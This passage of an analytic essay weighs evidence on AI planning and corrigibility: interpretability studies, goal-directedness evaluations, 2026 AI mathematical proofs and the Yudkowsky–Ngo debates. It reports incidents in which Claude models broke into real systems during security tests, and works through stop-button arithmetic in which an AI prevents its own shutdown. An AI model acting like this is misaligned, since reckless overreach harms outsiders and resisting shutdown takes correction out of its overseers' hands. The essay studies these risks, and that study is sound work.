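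So the written reasoning did determine the moves, and it was effectively a search one move deep, in which the models listed options, evaluated them and tended to pick a good one. Chen and colleagues suggest that ignoring distant positions may even be sensible if a model often predicts them wrongly. Their analysis covers one game and leaves out proprietary models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which played in the tournament, because their developers release only summaries of their reasoning. The strongest models may make better use of what they write.

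### A learned planner in Sokoban

The most complete evidence of search inside a network comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one bad push may make a level unsolvable, which makes planning useful. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that had learned the game by reinforcement learning. The agent had no built-in world model or search procedure, but its design let it repeat its computations several times before each move.

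For each square of the board, a probe read off whether the agent would later push a box from there, and in which direction. Together, these readings formed routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait before its first move, the routes improved during the wait. The agent began to benefit from extra time at about the same point in training that the routes appeared.

Bush and colleagues then altered the plans. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and changed its activations to rule out the short one. When they did this in the last layer, the agent took the long route 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% for random changes of similar size. In another 200 levels, they tried to make the agent push a box the long way round. This worked 80.6% of the time, compared with 4.1% for random changes.

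In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of how a network of the same design builds its plans.

1. Each square has activations that stand for moving up, down, left or right from there. The network first switches on a few of these next to the boxes and the targets.
2. Learned weights extend the resulting bits of path, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. These weights encode where each move leads, so they are part of a world model.
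3. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase its last few steps, so that another path can take over.
4. Where two directions compete on the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

When the researchers wiped the memory of the 59 groups of activations that hold these paths, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they wiped the other 37 groups. The network had trained on 10-by-10 boards, but the researchers used their understanding of its method to get it to solve a 40-by-40 level, by strengthening the weights that lengthen paths. They point out that the explanation of Claude's rhymes holds only for the prompts Anthropic tested, whereas theirs comes from the network's weights and so applies to any input.

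This network predicts where moves lead, scores paths and selects among them, which makes it consequentialist in the structural sense. Its scores don't quite match its training reward, which included a penalty of 0.1 for every step, because the values it gives paths don't reflect their length. The network still usually takes the shorter route, because a shorter path tends to connect a box with a target first. Taufeeque and colleagues consider this mismatch harmless, but it shows that a learned search can use a different score from the training reward.

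Sokoban also suits such a network unusually well because the network's activations form a grid that matches the board. The same weights apply at every square, so a rule for extending a path by one square works everywhere. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a network of a different design and in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but they say it is still unknown whether an ordinary agent in an ordinary environment would learn to plan.

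### Look-ahead and habit in one chess network

The chess program Leela Chess Zero normally combines a search written by programmers with a network that suggests moves. Erik Jenner and colleagues studied the network alone in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). They chose tactical puzzles that are hard to solve without considering later moves, and changed the network's activations one square at a time. The network's choice of first move was unusually sensitive to changes at the squares where pieces would move later in the solution. The researchers followed only one line of play in each puzzle, so they couldn't tell whether the network compares several.

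Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, continued earlier work on whether a chess network looks ahead and found evidence that it does. The network could process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though how it looked ahead varied a great deal with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles that the network gets wrong and concludes that its learned preferences for certain moves can override its look-ahead. So a network may contain both a search and stored responses, and the stored responses may determine what it does even when the search has found something better.

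### Good results from piecemeal rules

Other networks perform well without the general method people might expect. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a model to predict where planets would be in many simulated solar systems. All the orbits followed Newton's laws, and the model predicted them accurately. The researchers then tested whether it extrapolated from the quantities on which those laws depend, as a model that had learned Newtonian mechanics would. It mostly didn't, and behaved as if different laws of gravity held in different parts of the data.

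An engineer could use this model to predict a familiar kind of orbit but couldn't trust it to plan a new kind of mission. Accurate prediction therefore doesn't guarantee a world model good enough for planning in new situations. The result doesn't contradict the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which applies to agents that achieve many different goals, because this model only had to predict.

Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, used reinforcement learning to train three small language models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, to reason in writing and then choose the best move in noughts and crosses. Untrained models that had to answer in the same format were at most 8% accurate, while the trained models reached between 27 and 76%. In the best model, training made the activations reflect more clearly how far the game had progressed, which is visible on the board.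 Strategic facts, such as the need to block an opponent, also became somewhat clearer but stayed much less prominent.

The models also did badly on a simple test of generality. When the board is rotated, the best move rotates with it, but the models chose matching moves on rotated boards only about 57% of the time. Training had improved their play without giving them a method that works the same way in every orientation. However, the models are tiny by present standards, and a fact that is less prominent in a model's activations may still influence its choice.

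### Search, stored skill or both

Showing that a network searches is easier than showing that it doesn't. If researchers can rewrite an agent's plan and the agent follows the new one, it almost certainly uses plans. If they change its activations and its behavior stays the same, the plan may be somewhere else or in a form they didn't expect. The Sokoban results refute the idea that gradient descent can't produce search, while the negative results on rhymes and noughts and crosses are weaker evidence about larger models.

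For language models, "both, by task" fits the evidence better than "search" or "stored skill". Hanna and Ameisen think that a model learns to plan for a task if this lowers the loss enough and the model has the capacity, so models learn to plan for common tasks first, and larger models plan for more tasks. The result is a set of piecemeal planning abilities. Even within the same model, the mechanism for choosing between "a" and "an" differs from the one for rhymes. This is closer to Ngo's picture of competence than to premise 3. But Hanna and Ameisen also expect more pressure to plan when training exposes a model to the consequences of its own bad planning, as in reinforcement learning.

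Premise 3 requires a planner that works across many fields, and such a planner is more likely to be found in a model's written reasoning. The Sokoban network's method of extending paths is useless outside its grid, but a model can write out options and evaluate them as easily for a failed experiment as for a board game.

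## What capable AI systems have shown since 2021

Nobody has found one planner inside a large language model that serves every field, but people can also judge the 2021 argument by what AI systems have done since. In one of their later conversations, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed whether people at the tenth percentile of intelligence could outdo GPT-3, and Yudkowsky thought many of them could learn to beat it at six-digit multiplication. Five years later, a mathematician working with a language model proved the Riemann hypothesis.

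### Forecasts from the time of GPT-3

Ngo took GPT-3 as some evidence that a system can reason while pursuing hardly any goals. He said in his first conversation with Yudkowsky that he would have been significantly less optimistic if developers had needed to train language models to act in complex reinforcement learning environments before the models could reason.

Yudkowsky thought GPT-3 had only memorised shallow patterns. He later granted that it was some evidence for the view of Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, who had made something like a prediction of it. But GPT-3 didn't convince him that developers could scale the same design to 300 trillion parameters, train it on 10 trillion samples and get human-level performance.

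Developers have since made language models much larger and also used reinforcement learning to train them to solve problems and act as agents. Because they did both, nobody has tested Yudkowsky's doubt that more layers alone would be enough. Ngo's condition has partly failed. GPT-3 learned some reasoning from text, but the models that now do research got much of their skill from the kind of training he had been glad to avoid.

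Yudkowsky suggested that a shallow system might prove a theorem such as the ABC conjecture, a statement about the prime factors of two numbers and their sum, using proof patterns it learned by playing against itself. He wasn't sure this would work. Ngo replied that he had a different system in mind, one that understands mathematics more deeply than people do but perhaps nothing else, or only a few sciences.

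Ngo and Yudkowsky found it harder to agree about science. In the later conversation, Ngo imagined a successor to GPT-3 that could hold its own in a debate with an economics professor. Yudkowsky asked whether it would be repeating points it had read or making good new ones. He said that if it was repeating them, its skill had nothing to do with the ability to do science.

Ngo expected that AI without much general intelligence would become better at research than people of modest ability. Yudkowsky suspected that such systems would never become that good, which Ngo called a strong prediction. Although neither of them spelled this out, Yudkowsky's view implies that a trained network that does original research as well as experts must already have a good deal of general intelligence, so the rest of his argument ought to apply to it.

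### From chess to the galaxy

In January 2022, Ngo wrote a list of tasks in a comment on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*:

- A: win a chess game against a grandmaster
- B: write a poem as good as Shakespeare's
- C: solve the Riemann hypothesis
- D: found a billion-dollar company
- E: cure cancer
- F: found a ten-trillion-dollar company
- G: take over the USA
- H: solve the alignment problem
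- I: take over the galaxy

Raemon had argued that most plans for curing cancer are dangerous, and Ngo pointed out that the argument has the same structure for every task on the list. It clearly fails for chess. Ngo thought it very likely failed for the poem and guessed that it also failed for the Riemann hypothesis, but he was willing to concede that it works for the galaxy. This leaves open what it is about the tasks in between that would make training produce a dangerous agent, and at which task this starts.

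A commenter called DaemonicSigil answered that the danger depends on how hard a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. The Riemann hypothesis seemed very hard but isolated, so a safe system could probably solve it. DaemonicSigil thought that building a company to beat established competitors with a real product was more dangerous, because an AI that can work out how to outwit competitors is not far from realising that it could outwit people in general. Ngo asked why the danger should begin at that level of difficulty rather than at half or ten times that level. DaemonicSigil replied that nobody knows the exact threshold.

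Ngo himself proposed looking at comparative advantage. He didn't expect an AI capable of groundbreaking science to be narrow by the standards of 2022, but he hoped that, relative to humans, it would be much better at science than at taking over the world. He suggested that people use "agency" to mean something close to a comparative advantage at taking over the world. Humans have the opposite profile from the AI he hoped for, since they dominate the planet but still haven't proved the Riemann hypothesis.

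The reader MichaelStJules objected that this order of events might only reflect people's interests. Testing this would require comparing worlds where humanity's main goal was to prove the theorem with worlds where its main goal was conquest. The record of AI has the same problem, because developers choose what to train for.

### The proofs of 2026

In September 2026, an internal OpenAI model settled a question about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The question was the second of the seven Millennium Prize Problems to be solved, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*.

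On 6 October, OpenAI released proofs of several hundred further results. One was the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that doing even slightly better than the standard approximations is computationally intractable for many optimisation problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) quotes his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards this proof for years. She found the paper so badly written that nobody could read it without help from an AI, but she also wrote that it "invents a completely new bizarre code", built by a strange recursive construction and unlike the codes researchers had been using.

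The Riemann hypothesis says that all the zeros of a certain function lie on one line, apart from some that mathematicians already understand. It implies that the number of primes up to n never differs from a simple estimate by much more than √n. In August, Anthropic reported that an employee had asked an unreleased Claude model to try to prove the hypothesis. The model failed, but it raised the share of zeros known to lie on the line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. A proof in October showed that no zero is more than 3/8 away from the line, down from the previous limit of 1/2.

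On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a full proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), volunteers confirmed within a day that it proves the right statement, and several independent checking programs accepted it. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects that people will take longer to understand it, probably years.

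Alpöge, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), says he had the idea of combining two quite different methods that worked together in a simplified setting. He says he guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem, and that Claude "far outpaced" him from there.

Alpöge gives one example. Mathematicians had long been able to prove a version of the hypothesis for polynomials in place of whole numbers. The proof depends on functions vanishing to a high order, which means their derivatives vanish too, but whole numbers have no derivatives. Claude proposed to imitate each order of vanishing with a theta lift, an operation that turns functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another, and to chain √X of these together for a sum of length X, or a thousand for a sum of length one million. He expected this idea alone to astonish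 other mathematicians.

Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem, according to *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026). Specialists had regarded this problem since the 1970s as a warm-up for P versus NP. The second result makes it less likely that AI succeeded on the first famous theorem only because that theorem was unusually easy for it.

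### Whose forecast the proofs fit

A model from a general-purpose family proved the Riemann hypothesis, with a mathematician prompting it over several weeks. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) describes the prompting as judicious and patient. When Yudkowsky discussed the ABC conjecture, he had in mind a different kind of system, one that would have learned only formal proofs and never grasped mathematics as deeply as people do. A new kind of code and a chain of √X theta lifts are hard to describe as remixed sentences, and they count as good new points by the test Yudkowsky applied to the imaginary economist.

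Ngo had imagined an AI trained only on theorems, but Claude has a broad range of abilities, which fits Yudkowsky's expectation that abilities come together. Ngo's prediction about goals held up better. He expected provers far beyond human level with no goals about the world outside mathematics, and nothing in Alpöge's account suggests that Claude had any goal other than the proof. He also guessed correctly that the argument about dangerous plans fails for task C, and DaemonicSigil correctly forecast that a safe system could probably do the task.

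In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI agent that, when asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, turns the solar system into computing hardware. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, recalls this scenario and gives two interpretations of the proof. The proof may be a sign that the kind of superintelligence Bostrom and Yudkowsky warned about is close. Or the intelligence needed for it may not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding, so an AI could solve the hardest problems in those fields and still struggle to plan a wedding.

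*Riemann is Good News For Alignment* (Snider, 2026) defends a reading close to Ngo's. AI reached superhuman research before broad autonomy in the world, although developers were training for both, and Snider calls this order lucky. He adds that Claude could have tried to break into Harvard's mathematics department to look for someone else's solution, and that no such attempt made the news. There was work to steal, because Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared a long unfinished draft of a different proof with other mathematicians months earlier.

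But a model can't try to use a draft it doesn't know about, and there is no sign that Claude knew about this one. The proof also doesn't seem to have required anything that Anthropic wouldn't supply. Claude finished it with the resources it was given, whereas Bostrom's agent needed more computing power than it had. So the episode shows that an AI can do task C without seizing anything, but not what the same AI would do if seizing something were the only way.

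A commenter asked Snider how research differs from broad autonomy, apart from robots. According to Snider, people can leave Claude working unsupervised on a computer for weeks. An AI that keeps working on a proof for that long, despite one failed approach after another, already "wants" the proof in Soares's behavioural sense. This does not resolve the dispute over a goal that persists from one task to the next.

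Yudkowsky read the proof as a danger sign. In a reaction quoted by Mowshowitz, he called the Riemann hypothesis the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as a warning of dangerously advanced AI. He expected the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including building better AI. This is consistent with what he told Ngo in 2021, when he allowed only for a theorem mildly beyond human reach.

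It also suggests that Snider's lucky order may not be due to luck. Training works best where a machine can score the answer quickly and with few resources. A proof checker can do that, but it may take ten years to find out whether the founder of a new company was right. If this explanation is right, AI came to task C before task D because of how people train it. That would fit Ngo's comparative advantage, but the advantage might not last once developers find a way to score the other tasks.

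Experts' intuitions have poorly predicted which task on the list AI would manage next. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Task B is still hard to assess because readers have to judge a poem. Turner's forecast about novels at least included a procedure for judging them. Nothing yet tests the argument on tasks as large as F or G.

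### Software and the choice of experiments

Agents built on language models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This work is much less self-contained than proving a theorem, because the agent has to read other people's code, run programs, find out why they fail and change its plan. Memorised responses would not be enough, so these agents are evidence for Soares's view that long tasks require a system to keep steering past obstacles. But in nearly all such work the user sets the goal, as Christiano and MacDermott expected of capable systems.

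In 2021, Yudkowsky worried most about science, partly because a scientist has to design experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured this ability in *TasteVal*, using eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for every model. The researchers compared the results with the best attempt on each problem by 24 recruited human experts.

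Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as those best attempts. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

It is hard to picture an AI choosing experiments better than experts do without some search through possible set-ups and their results, whether in the network or in its written reasoning. So the result supports the view that research draws on outcome-directed search. It also refutes any hope that AI would be limited to analysing data people had collected.

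Ngo would emphasize that the model chose the experiments to answer a question someone had set. Its skill at this doesn't show whether it would choose experiments for a purpose of its own. Ngo had argued that AI could become very good at science well before it had large-scale motives. One would expect to see these results on the way to that point, but also if the motives came later.

### How fully models use their abilities

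A model that does badly at a task may lack the ability, or it may have the ability and not use it. Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to tell these apart. They gave models tasks that require gathering information, making a mental effort and carrying out a plan. They also tested the necessary skills separately on subtasks, and from these they estimated how well each model would do if it used its skills fully. Goal-directedness is then

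(actual result − result of acting at random) / (result with full use of its skills − result of acting at random).

Suppose a model has to build a tall tower from blocks whose heights it must measure first. Random stacking produces a tower of 20 centimetres. The model has the skills to reach 60 but builds only 50, so its score is (50 − 20) / (60 − 20) = 0.75. Perhaps it measured each block once when it could have averaged several measurements. A less skilled model that can reach only 30 centimetres, and does, scores 1.

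Most of the models, which came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, were not fully goal-directed. A model's goal-directedness score was fairly consistent across tasks and differed from its performance on them. Prompts meant to motivate the model changed the score only moderately.

Soares wrote in 2023 that competence and the full pursuit of a goal are nearly the same thing. If so, performance and goal-directedness should have been closely correlated. They weren't, which favours his critics. But the consistency across tasks counts against the view that pursuit depends entirely on context, since it suggests that a model has some general tendency to apply itself. The models date from early 2025 and all the tasks were short by present standards, so Soares could reasonably expect the gap to close in agents that succeed at projects lasting days. The researchers also assigned every goal,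 so the score can't measure any goals of the model's own.

### Steady errors and scattered errors

If a capable AI fails at a task because it is steadily pursuing something else, its failures should point in one direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned this into a measurement. They had models attempt the same task many times and split the average squared error into two parts:

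error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the average result is from the right one, and variance is how much the results scatter around their average. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance (variance / error).

Suppose a bakery asks two AI agents for 100 kilograms of flour and runs each of them five times. The first orders 119, 120, 120, 120 and 121 kilograms, as if it were aiming for too much flour. Its bias is 20 and its variance is 0.4, so its incoherence, the share of its mean squared error that comes from variance, is 0.4 / (20² + 0.4), or about 0.1%. The second seems muddled, ordering 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120 kilograms. Its average order is exactly right, so all its error comes from variance and its incoherence is 100%.

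Hägele and colleagues tested leading models on tasks including science questions and programming. In every case, the longer a model spent reasoning and acting, the more incoherent its failures became. Larger models were more coherent in some experiments and less coherent in others. The researchers also trained small networks of various sizes to imitate a step-by-step search for the lowest point of a function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, so they learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. The researchers concluded that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

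This bears on Soares's picture of a plan that refocuses whenever something knocks it off course. If each step of a task adds a random error of typical size 1, the typical error after 100 uncorrected steps is √100 = 10. If the system instead removes half of its accumulated deviation before each new step, the typical error levels off at about 1.15. So scatter that grows with the length of a task is a sign of weak steering, at least in the attempts that go wrong.

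Yudkowsky's defenders have two good replies. One is that the measurement concerns failures, which occur mostly on tasks near the limit of a model's ability. As models improve, they complete tasks on which they once made scattered errors, and agents that now finish a day's programming must be correcting many of their errors. The finding may therefore not apply to how models behave on tasks they can do well.

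The other reply is that the method measures distance from the answer the task calls for, so a steady pursuit of something else can look scattered. Suppose that five suppliers offer the second agent the same secret bonus, for orders of 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120 kilograms respectively. If the agent wants only the bonus and picks a supplier at random, it gets the bonus every time, but its incoherence measured in flour is still 100%. To rule this out, researchers would have to measure the outcomes that a hidden goal might concern, such as money or access to computers, and few experiments do. However, somebody who expects a hidden goal has to say what it is before such a test can begin, and scattered errors don't suggest one.

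### Break-ins during security tests

Between late July and early September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one incident, the model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt to conceal the behaviour in any of the four incidents.

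Computer scientists who doubted that AI would take over the world used to say what would change their minds. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, lists their warning signs, such as AI agents escaping containment and hacking websites in pursuit of "whatever strange goals they have", and AI solving major mathematical problems. He thinks these signs have appeared. His description fits the hacking in Anthropic's four cases but not the goals, because the models were trying to complete a hacking exercise that someone had asked them to do.

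People who agree with Yudkowsky can argue that the models didn't need a strange goal to harm outsiders. An ordinary task and a search strong enough to get past obstacles led them to do so, which fits his warning that the danger comes from the search itself. The models also kept going despite evidence that something was wrong. A system that weighs outcomes as people want it to should have given more weight to the risk of damaging a real company than to finishing the exercise.

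Ngo's side can answer that the models were reckless only in carrying out their assignment. Their goals came from their instructions, as in Christiano's account of a planner that people can redirect. The instructions also encouraged a mistaken belief about their surroundings, which explains much of their later behavior. An agent with its own goal might have used its internet access for something other than the test, and Anthropic found no sign of this.

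The models' lack of concealment is hard to interpret because a model that believes it is in a simulation, where breaking in is how it succeeds, has no reason to hide a break-in. Its openness would be reassuring if it had known that the systems were real and that their owners would object. Anthropic found that the models discounted the evidence that the systems were real, so they were neither simply ignorant nor fully aware. A model may have discounted the evidence because it reasoned badly or because accepting the conclusion would interfere with finishing the task. These look the same from the outside, but only in the second case would a goal have distorted the model's beliefs.

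## From outcome-directed search to resisting correction

Premise 5 of Yudkowsky's argument is a reason to doubt that an AI that ignores warning signs during a task will still stop when its makers tell it to. If an AI chooses actions for their outcomes, an attempt to stop it is one more obstacle to the outcome, and a capable AI is good at getting past obstacles.

### A stop button in numbers

Suppose an AI has a single task and scores 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it doesn't. It succeeds with probability 0.9 if nobody stops it, but there is a 0.2 probability that its makers will stop it before it finishes. The AI can leave the stop button alone, or it can prevent its makers from using the button at a cost of 0.05 on the same scale. The two plans are worth

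- leaving the button alone: 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72
- preventing its use: 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85

and the AI prevents its use. It needs no drive to survive for this, since the button matters to it only because a stopped AI can't finish the task. *Corrigibility*, a paper by Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), analyses problems of this kind. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* emphasises that the paper's results follow directly from maximising expected utility and don't depend on anything peculiar to shutdown.

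Now suppose the AI subtracts a penalty from the value of any plan that interferes with the button. A penalty above 0.13 brings the second plan below 0.72, and the AI leaves the button alone. More generally, let p be the chance of success without a stop, r the chance of a stop, c the cost of preventing it and k the penalty. The AI interferes only if

r × p > c + k.

Without any penalty, it would still leave the button alone if the chance of a stop were below 0.05 / 0.9, or about 5.6%.

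The inference from search to resistance therefore holds only if three things are true of the AI. It must score only outcomes, with no separate weight on how it brings them about. Its goal must be in force when its makers want to stop it. Its search must cover actions that affect the button. A chess program scores only wins, losses and draws, but it considers only legal moves, so it never compares 0.72 with 0.85. Christiano's planner takes its goal from each question, so it has no reason to defend the old goal once the user asks for something else.

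### Why a simple penalty didn't satisfy MIRI

MIRI's researchers wanted to solve more than the problem that a small penalty of 0.14 appears to fix. They looked for a utility function that would also make an AI keep the button working, not try to get its makers to press it, and not build a successor without one.

Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute proposed compensating the AI for being stopped. In the example, the AI would receive 0.9 whenever its makers pressed the button, the same value it could expect from carrying on. Leaving the button alone is then worth 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.90, and preventing its use is still worth 0.85, so the AI doesn't interfere. But the amount has to be exactly right. If the compensation were 1, being stopped for certain would be worth more than doing the task, so the AI would have a reason to get itself stopped. Even with the right amount,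 the AI has no reason to keep the button working, and would let it break if maintaining it lowered the AI's expected value by 0.01.

Soares told Shah that the researchers had hoped to show that the tension between corrigibility and useful optimisation was only superficial, and added, "We failed." They also rejected many ideas that didn't go into the 2015 paper. Yudkowsky recalled a roomful of people at a workshop spending several days on increasingly complicated descriptions of a system that would let people shut it down without steering them into doing so, with someone finding a fault in each proposal. He concluded that corrigibility is "moderately strongly contrary" to being good at planning, not merely independent of it. This is what he means by calling corrigibility unnatural.

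These failures are good evidence that no simple utility function makes a system accept correction. They are weaker evidence about neural networks, because nobody has to write down a formula for a network's goals before training it. Yudkowsky anticipated this objection and replied that whatever makes a system good at getting results also makes it hard to correct, even if it contains no explicit utilities. He also mocked papers that announce a solution after using reinforcement alone to train a system that can't imagine situations it has never met. If such a system never learns from shutdowns, it doesn't learn to avoid them. He considered this irrelevant to powerful AI, but it confirms that the inference from outcome-directed search to resisting correction holds only if the search takes the shutdown button into account.

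### An AI that is unsure what its makers want

Another approach gives the AI a reason to welcome the stop. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the AI doesn't know its goal at the outset and treats people's behaviour as evidence about it. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 0.8 probability that its makers want the task done, and a 0.2 probability that success would be a disaster worth −1. It also believes that they will press the button only if success would be a disaster. Leaving the button alone is worth 0.72, as before. Preventing its use is now worth

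0.8 × 0.9 − 0.2 × 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.49,

because the AI would carry on in exactly the cases where it should have stopped.

This works only if pressing the button gives the AI information about its goal. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes situations in which programmers' errors remove the incentive to obey. If the programmers leave out the possibility that the task does harm, the AI treats the press as a mistake, and the values return to 0.72 and 0.85.

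Shah raised CIRL with Yudkowsky in November 2021. He pointed out that a CIRL agent would ask people relevant questions, be very careful about irreversible actions and meanwhile do things that are good under almost any goal it might turn out to have. Yudkowsky replied that he would do the same if he woke up in an alien world, even though he is not corrigible. Such an AI asks questions because the answers are evidence. Once it has learned all it can from people, it has no further reason to let them stop it. Shah agreed, but said that by then it should have learned what they want.

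Soares answered that corrigibility is for the case where the AI hasn't ended up with the right goal. If its makers could be sure that it would, they could simply run it. They need the button because they may have made a mistake on the first attempt, perhaps in the part of the system that is supposed to learn from them. This is a strong objection to relying on CIRL for correction. Shah, however, disagreed with Yudkowsky about how likely people are to aim a planner at good ends, not about premise 5.

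Shah also asked Soares whether, if his intelligence were enhanced, he could write a plan to help an alien civilisation that left the aliens able to correct it. Soares said he could but wouldn't be motivated to. He also granted that a powerful optimiser that only produced corrigible plans for a given goal would solve most of the problem, but he thinks aiming the optimiser is the hard part. So he accepts that a capable mind could plan within such limits, and premise 5, like premises 3 and 4, is then a claim about what training produces by default.

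### Obedience and paperclips

In the first of the 2021 conversations, Ngo suggested that developers could train for obedience. He thought something like obedience was as plausible a rough goal for a mind as making paperclips. If an agent learned from a lot of data that roughly rewarded obedience, he expected obedience to become a constraint about as strong as the human survival instinct. People sometimes act against that instinct, but he considered a constraint of that strength a pretty good starting point.

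Yudkowsky asked whether Ngo meant as strong as the human instinct to explicitly maximise genetic fitness, which people don't have. He said that strong selection for one thing produces other things that correlate with it during the selection. An AI trained for obedience might, for example, come to want high ratings from the people it is supposed to obey. Ngo replied that human ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection couldn't have made them want it.

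The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) similarly argues in his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* that language models learn human concepts such as honesty and helpfulness from text early in their development, which makes these concepts more likely to shape the models' goals. He acknowledges that a system can understand a concept without being motivated by it. Still, this difference from evolution weakens Yudkowsky's comparison.

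Yudkowsky also said that a desire for paperclips would be much easier to instil than obedience, even if training could produce exactly the simple desire developers intended. When Ngo asked why, Yudkowsky repeated his comparison between a hunter-gatherer and a book of regulations, which is an argument against replacing a planner with rules rather than against giving a planner the goal of obedience. They meant to return to the question, but Ngo suggested starting the next conversation on a different topic, and Yudkowsky didn't fully answer the question in that conversation.

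One possible reason is that the number of paperclips in the world on a given date doesn't depend on who asked for them, whereas obedience depends on what people ask, which the AI can influence. Obedience is also easy to define badly. Suppose an assistant's developers tell it to switch itself off, and it predicts that it will get 50 more instructions that day if it stays on. If its goal is to obey as many instructions as possible, it will disobey this one so it can obey the other 50. The developers need an assistant whose goal is to follow its current instruction, even if that means obeying fewer in total.

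Soares gave a different reason for expecting obedience to be harder to instil. He argued that training on problems in many fields repeatedly rewards general methods of getting results, because those methods help with every problem, but that the problems don't contain what people want from an AI. Yudkowsky likewise expected an AI's abilities, but not its corrigibility, to carry over from harmless tasks to powerful ones. This is the sharp left turn that Soares later described. Shah answered that internet text contains a great deal about human values, and that training on human feedback is not so far removed from those values. He saw no strong reason to expect either success or failure.

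Tallinn pointed out that following rules earns trust. Ngo agreed that this is a good reason to want an AI that follows rules at some high level. However, it doesn't make such an AI any easier to train.

Ngo accepts premises 1 and 2, that solving hard problems takes planning. He rejects premise 5 because he sees no reason why training a planner should leave it scoring only outcomes.

### Preferences about what happens on the way

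Byrnes (2021), in *Consequentialism and corrigibility*, traced an AI's resistance to correction to what its preferences are about. A preference about future states ranks plans by how the world will be after they end, usually long after. Other preferences can depend on anything, including what happens during the plan. People have many of these. In Byrnes's example, "going to the football game" is a bundle of actions and expectations that covers the journey and the game as well as what comes afterwards.

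He sketched an AI that makes paperclips and remains corrigible. It assesses how well each plan fits the idea "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips" and how well it fits "the humans will remain in control", then picks a plan that does well on both. In the stop-button example, suppose a plan that leaves the button alone gets 1 for human control, a plan that prevents its use gets 0, and control has weight w. Leaving the button alone then scores 0.72 + w and preventing its use scores 0.85, so the AI leaves the button alone whenever w is above 0.13, the same threshold as for the penalty.

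The word "remain" is essential because an AI that cared only that people ended up in control could take control from them for a century and then give it back. A ranking of final states cannot express a preference against people losing control in the meantime.

An AI might change itself to remove its concern for human control. Byrnes answered that the AI wouldn't choose a plan to do so, because the plan would score badly on human control, though the AI might still change itself by accident. He conceded that an AI that cared only about paperclips would make more of them than one that also cared about human control. But humans have preferences about both outcomes and other things, and they are still competent enough to have invented rocket engines.

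In his reply to Yudkowsky, Byrnes agrees that a powerful AI will have preferences about the distant future, and criticises people who hope to build one without them. He rejects only the assumption, which premise 5 needs, that it will have no other preferences. The coherence arguments don't establish that assumption, since an agent can choose consistently while caring about how things happen.

One reader of the sketch pointed out that MIRI's work had not been limited to preferences about future states. The utility function in the 2015 paper covers the AI's first action, its next observation and its second action, which together make up the complete history in the paper's small example. Byrnes admitted that he had missed a similar feature of Armstrong's work. Another reader cited Alex Turner's result that preferences about whole courses of events would lead to even more power-seeking than preferences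 about states. Caring about how things happen therefore doesn't make an AI corrigible unless it cares about the right features.

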